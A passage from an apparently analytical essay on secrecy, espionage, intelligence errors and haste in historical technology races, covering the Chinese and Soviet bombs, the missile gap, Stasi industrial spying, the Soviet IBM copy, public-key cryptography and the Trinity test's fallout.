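The Soviets also refused to share their hydrogen bomb technology, but this refusal delayed China very little. Chinese physicists had an incomplete version of the layered design that the Soviets had tested in 1953, although it is unclear how they got it. They studied it for about a year before deciding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Their colleagues also borrowed every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, but found only a sentence crediting a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's, with no hint of what the idea was. China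 still held its first hydrogen bomb test in December 1966, 26 months after its first atomic test, which was faster than any of the other four early nuclear powers had made that step.

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no influence over it. According to the Nuclear Museum, China built a new, secret weapons laboratory because the Soviet Union knew where every existing Chinese nuclear site was.

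### Does assistance spread the bomb?

Political scientists have compared many countries to test whether aid usually helps, because a few histories cannot show this. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counts a country as having received "sensitive" assistance if a capable supplier state helped it design or build a bomb, gave it a significant amount of bomb material, or helped it build a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Of the twelve countries that received such assistance, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the other 144.

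Kroenig then estimates how assistance changes a country's chance of acquiring weapons in a given year, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. In simplified form the model is:

yearly chance = baseline chance × e^(2.093 × assistance + effects of the other factors)

Assistance is coded as 1 for a country that has received it and 0 for one that has not. It multiplies the chance of acquisition by about 8.1 (e^2.093), an increase of 711 per cent. The chance is usually still small. The data contain nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 0.15 per cent a year, and eight times that is a little over 1 per cent.

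The difficulty is selection, because countries that want nuclear weapons are more likely to ask for help, as Mao did, and might have acquired weapons more often even without it. Kroenig deals with part of this by matching recipients with similar countries that received no help, and the estimated increase rises to more than 1,200 per cent. But he matches them on things like wealth and rivalries, and countries that are alike in those ways can still differ in whether they want a bomb. His analysis of the 18 countries that had weapons programmes is a fairer comparison. There the estimated increase falls to 338 per cent, which means that assistance multiplies the chance of acquiring weapons by a little over four.

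That figure rests on very few cases, though the overall finding holds when Kroenig removes China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. His categories also leave out some help. His list of recipients excludes Britain, whose scientists worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union, which stole information. Counting them as unaided probably makes assistance look less important than it was. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept turning it down, but his own list records French help with plutonium in 1980.

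The Chinese case gives some reason to think the effect is real. Mao's desire for a bomb hardly changed during the 1950s, while Soviet help grew and shrank largely with Khrushchev's need for Mao's support. China's progress on its factories followed Soviet help more closely than it followed Mao's desire.

Other studies cover civilian help, which Kroenig mostly leaves out. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation and found that countries with more of them were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they received technical aid related to making and processing nuclear fuel from the International Atomic Energy Agency,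 the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Selection is a particular problem for this result, because a government that secretly plans a bomb has good reason to request that kind of aid.

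## Misjudging rivals whose progress is hidden

Khrushchev knew roughly how far the Chinese bomb programme had got, because Soviet engineers were building much of it until 1960. Most governments in a technology race know far less about their rivals' progress, and a wrong guess about it can change the pace of the race as much as a leak can.

When a rival hides its progress, analysts have only a few facts, such as a published paper or a test flight, and fill in the rest with assumptions about what the rival wants and can do. Frightened analysts tend to assume the worst, while complacent ones assume there is plenty of time. Politicians set budgets to match the resulting estimate. The rival sees the budgets, or the weapons they pay for, and reacts to them even if the estimate was wrong.

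A leader that overrates its rival will hurry and may use none of its lead for safety work, while one that underrates its rival may put off safety work or talks until it is too late.

### The German bomb

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Germany had started work on fission early and had captured laboratories and materials across Europe. But in 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the labour and raw materials. Research continued on a small scale.

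The Allies did not learn of this decision, but they saw signs of it. German scientists were still publishing on subjects that American censors had closed, and British codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding a bomb programme. In *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, Joshua Rovner reviews Vince Houghton's history of atomic intelligence and describes how General Groves and others explained these signs away. They took the German publications for a trick to make outsiders relax, and they gave the codebreakers' finding little weight because they had no direct access to the messages. Groves would not infer the lack of a German bomb programme from German openness, even though Flerov had correctly inferred an American one from American silence. Once Groves treated missing evidence as a sign of good German security, almost nothing he could learn from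 a distance would have changed his mind.

The Americans therefore sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, to follow the invading armies across Europe and capture German physicists and their papers. In November 1944, more than two years after the German decision, the mission found documents in Strasbourg that convinced its members that Germany would not get a bomb. In the meantime the Allies had sent three commando raids and 140 bombers against the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany. Even in December 1944, an American agent, Moe Berg, took a pistol to Werner Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich. He chose not to kill Heisenberg because he concluded that Germany had no advanced programme.

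Rovner thinks that the Americans' mistakes were reasonable, because a false alarm did little harm in a war they were already fighting, while missing a real German bomb could have been disastrous. This is a fair judgement of the intelligence work, but fear of Germany also drove the American bomb programme, and some who had urged it on later regretted doing so. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein as saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

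Better intelligence would probably have changed less than Einstein hoped. When Roosevelt ordered faster work in October 1941, Germany had not yet made its decision, so no spy could have reported it. When the news arrived, the work continued at full speed. Timothy McDonnell, another reviewer, writes that only the reason for it changed, as officials began to see the Soviet Union as a future enemy. The United States was also still fighting Japan and had already built most of the huge plants it needed. Learning the truth in 1942 might have slowed the project, but by late 1944 too many people had other reasons to finish it.

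### The Soviet bomb

After overestimating Germany's progress, Groves underestimated the Soviet Union's. He predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

American intelligence analysts were less extreme, but their forecasts became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts through the files of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive found that they were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. That date implied that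 the Soviets would need almost eight years from Hiroshima, but they took four.

The analysts based their forecast on uranium. They took Soviet ore reserves from geological surveys made before the war, and believed that Western export controls were keeping useful equipment out of the country. For everything else they used the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was:

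June 1947 + 31 months = January 1950

This worst-case estimate turned out to be close. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The analysts had estimated the pace almost exactly, though they were wrong about the starting date by six months. But they regarded January 1950 as an extreme and preferred a date more than three years later because they trusted the ore figures.

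The analysts held to those figures despite strong evidence against them. From December 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only likely use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and this amount could yield up to 60 tons of metal a month, more than Kurchatov had needed for his entire first reactor. The analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. They set the idea aside because, by their own figures, the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply two such reactors.

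Several scientists and diplomats outside the intelligence agencies made more accurate forecasts, saying in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Nancy Gallagher, a third reviewer of Houghton's book, argues that officials shut these people out because they favoured international control of atomic energy, and that a forecast of slow Soviet progress suited those who wanted to keep the American monopoly. She thinks the comforting forecast did harm. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, believed there was time to find an "antidote" to the bomb before the Soviets had one, and he set conditions that they were certain to refuse. A more worried government might have offered better terms. It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted them, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945.

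The Soviet government did not announce its first atomic test, to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. It did not know that the Americans could detect the test. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust, which set off the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. In January 1950 he decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that April the government report NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending.

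McDonnell doubts that the Soviet test caused the decision on the hydrogen bomb. Truman had asked for a study of faster atomic work in July 1949, before the test, and the resulting report presented the increase it recommended as a continuation of earlier plans. But the report added that the Soviet explosion had made the increase more urgent, and much of its case was for making more atomic bombs rather than developing a new kind. Gallagher describes the debate over the hydrogen bomb as a response to the Soviet test. The Americans would probably have expanded their arsenal anyway, and the surprise probably made them do it faster.

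### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, which had no defence against it. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December American analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use as early as mid-1960, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States planned to have far fewer by then, and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap".

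The figure of 500 began as a forecast of Soviet bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955, American officers in Moscow counted 28 new long-range bombers at an air display. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that production would grow. They forecast a force of around 500, which was also the number they thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found runs such as 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 with nothing in between, which meant that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast was collapsing when Sputnik went up. Kaplan writes that the Air Force simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

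Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and American analysts accepted this as fact. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that he hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete and should give way to Soviet demands. The estimates that American agencies approved in February 1960 show how well the bluff worked, at least on the numbers:

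| Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a forecast. The Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles in mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700. These differences match the services' interests, since a large Soviet force was an argument for giving the Air Force more money and the other services less. But even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true number, and the CIA overestimated too, although it had no missiles of its own to pay for. Self-interest therefore explains why the forecasts differed better than it explains why they were all too high.

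They all assumed that the Soviets would build large numbers of the missile they were testing. It flew well, but it was enormous, needed elaborate launch sites and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts could track test flights by radar but could not observe that decision.

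By spring 1960 the analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The analysts still concluded that the missiles could exist despite the lack of firm evidence.

At that point they had a good argument, because American spy planes had photographed so little of the country. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Soviets had ten launch sites scattered at random. If the photographs covered a tenth of the likely areas, the chance of missing all ten sites would be:

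0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

If they covered half of those areas, it would be:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 per cent

By 1961, failing to find Soviet missiles was much stronger evidence that few existed than it had been in 1959, because American intelligence could see more of the country. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were likely to be. Their new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91. The Air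 Force still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 in 1961. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

Sputnik helped to sustain the error because it proved that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, and many Americans took this as evidence that the Soviets were building hundreds. Bird and Bird write that the United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapon programmes at once.

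### Why the United States still built a thousand missiles

Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 ICBMs would be enough. The United States eventually deployed about 1,000 of one type alone, the Minuteman, although its leaders had known since 1961 that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist.

One reason was that the number did not depend only on the Soviet total. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* argued that a country determined not to strike first needs a force that can survive a surprise attack, and that a "mere missile gap" matters little to a country with such a force. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, thought deterrence required roughly ten times Eisenhower's figure, or 200 to 400 missiles, which still leaves at least 600 unexplained.

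Domestic bargaining probably accounts for many of the Minuteman missiles. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, wanted 10,000, and many members of Congress also wanted a large force. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, settled on 1,000, which one Pentagon adviser later described as a round number. Analysts also still expected the Soviets to want several hundred ICBMs, and thought they could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. Plans were slow to shrink once made. In December 1963 the government was still aiming for 1,200 Minutemen, down from 1,300, according to Gordon in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. One reason he gives for slowing the deployment is the risk of technical trouble with an improved version.

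The false estimate did more to start the build-up than to determine its final size. It created programmes, contractors and expectations that outlasted the estimate itself.

Revealing the truth did not calm the Soviets either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly made clear that the United States knew it was ahead. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff, but the Soviet Union was still behind. It had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, but these could reach only Europe and other nearby regions. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they were close enough to hit the United States. He had several motives, including defending Cuba, but the exposure of Soviet weakness was probably one of them.

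### Deception and Soviet biological weapons

Khrushchev had claimed to have missiles that did not exist in order to frighten the Americans. American intelligence later planted evidence of a fictitious weapons programme for the Soviets to find, and this deception may have helped to bring about a real Soviet programme.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and had the American stocks destroyed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own work into the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme covered weapons against people, livestock and crops, and part of it took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

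People in the Soviet biological weapons programme seem to have believed they were competing with an American one. They assumed the United States would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention and thought it was ahead in genetics. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the danger of the Americans catching up as a reason to put performance before safety. If so, they accepted less safety to compete with an American programme that had already ended.

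In *Polyakov's Run*, the historian and former diplomat Garthoff (2000) suggested that American intelligence had encouraged Moscow to believe in a hidden American biological weapons programme. The Americans sent false reports of one through several channels, including Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for them. Garthoff asked whether the deception had backfired.

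The deception cannot have started the Soviet programme. British intelligence was reporting on Soviet germ warfare in 1924, and after the Second World War Soviet researchers drew on two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American wartime programme. So by the 1970s the Soviet Union already had specialists and institutes with an interest in expansion. Its leaders had other reasons to distrust Nixon's announcement. The United States had run a large programme until 1969, and a government that planned to break the treaty would easily suspect others of doing the same. Fear of falling behind in genetics would also have been a reason to expand, even without reports from spies.

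Garthoff's claim is therefore plausible only in a weaker form, that the false reports gave supporters of expansion a useful argument and made it harder for anyone to propose stopping. A stronger claim would need evidence that the reports reached the few Politburo members and generals who made the decision, and that those men might otherwise have decided differently. Most of what is known about the programme comes from scientists who heard about these decisions second-hand. Later documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior ministers under Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and discussed how to conceal it, but they do not settle whether leaders who were hiding a violation believed that the Americans were hiding one too.

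### When ignorance kept the peace

Telling rivals about progress is not always better than hiding it, because secrecy has sometimes prevented a reaction. South Africa assembled its first atomic bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, and kept them secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that no rival started a programme in response, although South Africa's relations with both superpowers were hostile. Secrecy may have mattered less than this suggests, because few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known, and the superpowers already had thousands.

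The Soviet bomb is a better example. While the Americans expected it to arrive in 1953, they had little reason to hurry, and NSC 68 came only after they discovered that the Soviets had already tested one. Soviet secrecy delayed a large American reaction for about four years, most of the time the Soviets needed. But secrecy could only delay the reaction, and the shock probably made it stronger.

Openness has also started races. Eisenhower gave the American satellite project a low priority until Sputnik showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months afterward, and reports of a planned Soviet flight around the moon later hastened Apollo 8. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have built up its missiles so quickly if Khrushchev had backed his boasts with real missiles. This is doubtful, because Sputnik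 did back up a Soviet boast, and it made the Americans spend more.

Knowledge of a rival seems most likely to calm a race when it shows a wide gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same pattern from a formal model. But the knowledge has to arrive before the leader has committed itself, and when the leader has no other strong reason to continue. The news from Strasbourg showed a very wide gap but changed nothing, because the bomb was nearly ready and had other purposes by then. The satellite photographs of 1961 helped the government plan its weapons purchases more sensibly, but the missile programmes were already under way. Satellite photographs had more effect later in the decade, when analysts could track the Soviet force accurately. The analysts predicted that it would grow towards the size of the American force, but McNamara and President Johnson still chose to limit the American arsenal.

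Being able to check on a rival can matter more than knowing its current strength. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a group of scientists whether distant instruments and a few inspections could detect secret nuclear tests. Military leaders and weapons scientists had been telling the president that the Soviets would never accept the checks an agreement needed. Killian's group thought a test ban could be verified, and Eisenhower opened the negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

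## What secrecy costs its keeper and copying costs the copier

Secrecy can slow the country that imposes it, because its own engineers also lose access to the hidden results. Copying can also harm the copier, because a country that takes its designs from abroad may stop producing its own. There were only a few nuclear bomb programmes, and they differed in many ways, so both effects are easier to measure in patents and factories, which offer thousands of cases.

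### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. An inventor under an order got no patent while it lasted, needed permission to tell anyone about the invention, and could not appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts 11,182 orders up to June 1945, or about one for every 25 patent applications. At the height of the war, the orders covered between a quarter and a third of applications in the broad field that included radar.

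Any one of four government agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted it. Most orders therefore lasted until November 1945, when the office cancelled nearly all of them at once, except those on nuclear inventions.

Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. He used the mass cancellation instead. Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 waited more than two years longer for a patent than similar ordinary ones, while those from 1945 waited hardly any longer. If officials kept to the same standards throughout the war, a difference between early and late secret patents should reflect how long the secrecy lasted. In simplified form:

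effect of long secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945)

Each bracket compares how likely later patents were to cite secret and ordinary patents from the same field and year. Among firms without government research contracts, long secrecy made a later citation nearly 15 per cent less likely. The missing citations would have come mainly from inventions made three or four years afterwards. The difference then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed the next inventions rather than prevented them. Gross found no such loss for firms with these contracts, which could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

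Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. In the late 1940s, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a firm with hardly any secret ones. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some firms may have kept inventing without seeking patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the drop, because large firms are better placed to rely on trade secrets, but small firms reacted more strongly.

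To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. The search covered only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

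The orders kept inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only in 1945, as the secrecy ended. But a count of printed words cannot detect spying. In 1944, for example, Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a proximity fuse, a secret American device that made a shell explode when it came near its target. The study is therefore much better evidence of how secrecy harmed American firms than of how much it delayed foreign ones. Even the total American harm is uncertain, because the fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

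### East German spies and East German research

Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and East Germany relied heavily on spies to get around the restrictions. The Stasi, the country's ministry for state security, recorded 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West between 1968 and 1989. The items ranged from documents to sample microchips. The database recording them survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

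Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's keywords to sort these items into 16 industries. For each industry they estimated productivity in both Germanys, meaning the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then tested whether the gap narrowed after more information had arrived. Their main result, simplified, is:

change in the gap over three years = −0.049 × items received + effects of other factors

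The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. "Items received" means the number per million euros of the industry's output over the previous three years. An increase of 1.4 items, one standard deviation, narrowed the gap by about 0.07, which means the ratio fell by roughly 7 per cent.

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, in many cases probably because they had lost their jobs or retired. When they used only the changes in information that followed these exits, the estimated effect was more than twice as large. They also found that the stolen information did not generally predict productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it.

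The total effect is less certain. In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The 2017 version implied only about 6 per cent. Both effects are small compared with the productivity gap between the two countries. On the 2017 figures, East German productivity in 1989 was about 35 per cent of the West German level. Using the larger estimate, it would have been about 30 per cent without the spying.

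East Germany spied on electronics far more than on any other industry, but still fell further behind West Germany in it. West German productivity in electronics was 376 per cent higher than East German in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent without the spying. Across all industries, most of the benefit came from items that Stasi evaluators had graded "very valuable", which were under 3 per cent of those they graded. But items with low grades also seemed to help, so the grades may not be very reliable. Industries that were already close to the Western level gained most, presumably because their engineers had the tacit knowledge to use the stolen material.

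East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output went with about 0.16 fewer applications, which is half the East German average. The estimate is imprecise. Patents were also a poor measure of research in East Germany because most inventors had to let other state enterprises use their work freely, as Hünermund and Hipp (2024) explain in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*. But the result fits historical accounts in which money that might have gone into research went into theft.

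Cutting research may have made sense where spies could get the same results for less money. The simulations in the 2017 version suggest that extra East German research would have replaced only about a quarter of the productivity that spying added. But a spy can deliver only what somebody else has already done. In 1986 the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants supplied material in 1988. By then Western and Japanese firms were already selling such chips.

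The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical spying a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness research needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. They disagree partly because they judge it by different standards. Spying that helps a country keep up may not help it overtake anyone. Meyersson accepts this limit, saying of espionage in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader."

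Evidence also suggests that the stolen knowledge did not ruin East German inventors. Hünermund and Hipp traced more than 25,000 of them after 1990, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Those in fields with more espionage were more likely to keep patenting in reunified Germany. Taking apart the best Western products may have trained them well, even if it left less money for original work.

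### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

The Soviet Union made a similar choice on a larger scale when it copied the IBM System/360, a family of computers IBM announced in 1964. The models ranged from small to very large but all ran the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its software. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, a chief designer of the Soviet copies, reports that 26 institutes and design bureaus worked on computers and their components, and more than thirty plants made them.

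V. K. Levin led the pilot project for a compatible family of Soviet computers. His account, the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, describes a commission's decision in January 1967 to copy the structure of a foreign machine exactly, so that Soviet users could run its software. Officials kept considering British and German models until the end of 1969, when they chose IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision to follow IBM about ten years before the article. Some officials may have wanted this by then, but it is unlikely to have been settled policy so soon after IBM's announcement.

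The main gain from copying IBM was software. Levin writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a full set of operating systems, databases and programming tools, and that copying IBM's software provided one immediately. Much of the necessary information was not secret, because IBM had to give its customers manuals, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them.

The Soviet decision to copy IBM's System/360 moved money and factories away from independent design. Soviet engineers had already built a fast and original machine, the BESM-6, and Bashir Rameev had developed the idea of a compatible family in his Ural computers. The institute behind the BESM-6 still went on to design the Elbrus supercomputers. Copying also guaranteed a lag, because engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had released it. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in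 1965, and production of the Soviet versions began in 1972.

Historians and engineers disagree about whether this choice caused the lasting Soviet lag in computing. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov criticize the government for ignoring alternatives that leading scientists proposed. But their own archival work shows that Soviet leaders had already accepted in 1967 that the gap was growing. That year the government also planned new factories and more domestic design, but it did not fully carry out those plans. Levin defends the decision by arguing that IBM's European competitors also fell behind.

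Przhijalkovskiy's history points to components as a cause of the Soviet lag. An advanced type of chip was already in IBM, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi computers in 1984, but it reached Soviet mass production only late in the third series of Soviet copies. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi sold computers that ran IBM's software and competed with IBM very well, so following IBM's design did not by itself make a manufacturer fall behind. These companies had good chips and demanding customers, which Soviet plants mostly lacked. Copying made the Soviet lag harder to close, but probably did not create it.

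### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that sharing a key was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. Ellis did not know a mathematical way to do this, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973.

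The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number *n*, and publishes *n* and a second number *e*. The sender turns the message into a number *M* and calculates a coded number *C*. The recipient recovers *M* with a private number *d*:

C = remainder of M^e ÷ n

M = remainder of C^d ÷ n

Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out *d*, but finding the primes from a very large *n* is extremely hard. With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *e* can be 3, which makes *d* equal to 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, because 4^3 is 64 and dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Cocks used the special case in which *e* equals *n*.

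GCHQ kept all this secret. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea without knowing of the British work. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ was nearly seven years ahead on the idea and about three and a half years ahead on a working method. GCHQ did not acknowledge that it had been first until 1997.

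GCHQ made little use of its lead because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time and it already had ways of delivering keys. Public-key cryptography became far more valuable when strangers needed to trade over computer networks, and they could use it only if the method was public. Publication in 1973 would have let many more people work on the idea, though it would not have created that market immediately, since cheap computers were still years away. Diffie and Hellman saw that public-key cryptography could also provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, a use the GCHQ mathematicians had apparently missed.

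### When secrecy lengthens a lead

A control on knowledge can delay both the rival and its holder, and it changes the lead as follows:

change in lead = delay to the rival − delay to the holder

If secrecy delays a rival by two years and the leader's own next step by six months, the lead grows by eighteen months. If the rival would have found the idea within three months anyway, the same policy shortens the lead by three months, because the leader still loses six. If both sides lose the same amount of time, the lead doesn't change, but everyone reaches the technology later.

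Governments usually see either how much secrecy slows their rivals or how much it slows their own side, but not both. Gross measured delays to American inventors, but nobody has measured how much longer Germany or Japan took because they could not read the secret patents. GCHQ's secrecy may have kept public-key cryptography from foreign governments for a few years, but the agency gained little capability in that time. American secrecy about gas centrifuges may even have shortened the country's lead, because few outsiders could challenge the mistaken wartime judgment of them.

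A control harms its holder less if the people who need the knowledge can still share it, as American military contractors could. Ending the control on time also helps. Once a rival has found the answer, the control no longer adds to the rival's delay, but it still keeps the answer from the holder's own researchers. The wartime rules allowed officials to lift an order when the enemy had comparable technology, but one official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave the order in place.

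## Haste, accidents and the sharing of safety technology

The officials who left wartime secrecy orders in place were being cautious with information. Nuclear and space programmes of the same period took much bigger risks with radiation, untested reactors and rockets, often to meet a deadline. A deadline alone does not prove that a race caused an accident, because the people involved were also working with new materials and machines, usually with no outside inspector who could stop them.

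### The Trinity test

The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so the race that started the project was over. The forecast was better for 18 and 19 July, but General Groves ordered the test for the 16th. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) explains that he chose this date because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a working bomb. Groves also expected a success to affect the wording of the ultimatum to Japan, according to a passage in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*.

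Rain was dangerous because it could wash *fallout*, the radioactive dust from the explosion, onto a small area. When a storm arrived, the test's leaders waited ninety minutes for it to pass. They had chosen 4 a.m. so that few people would see the flash, and Carr describes the delay as a sacrifice of secrecy for safety and diplomacy. The sacrifice was small, and waiting two more days would not have let any rival catch up, though Truman would have started the talks without knowing the test's result.

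Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* reports that a physicist, Joseph Hirschfelder, first raised fallout as a possible problem only six months before the test. Groves feared legal liability, and army agents mapped everyone living within forty miles, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. About 140 soldiers stood ready to evacuate people, with a cover story about exploding gas shells. The planners still missed some residents, including a couple and their grandson who lived near a canyon where radiation was high. The National Security Archive reports that fallout contaminated more than 1,100 square miles, and that medical staff later checked on the family without telling them why.

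The planners recognized the danger so late because they were inexperienced, but that does not explain why they failed to warn the people they had found. A warning would have revealed the test. Rivalry determined the date of the test, but secrecy probably did more to leave residents unprotected.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

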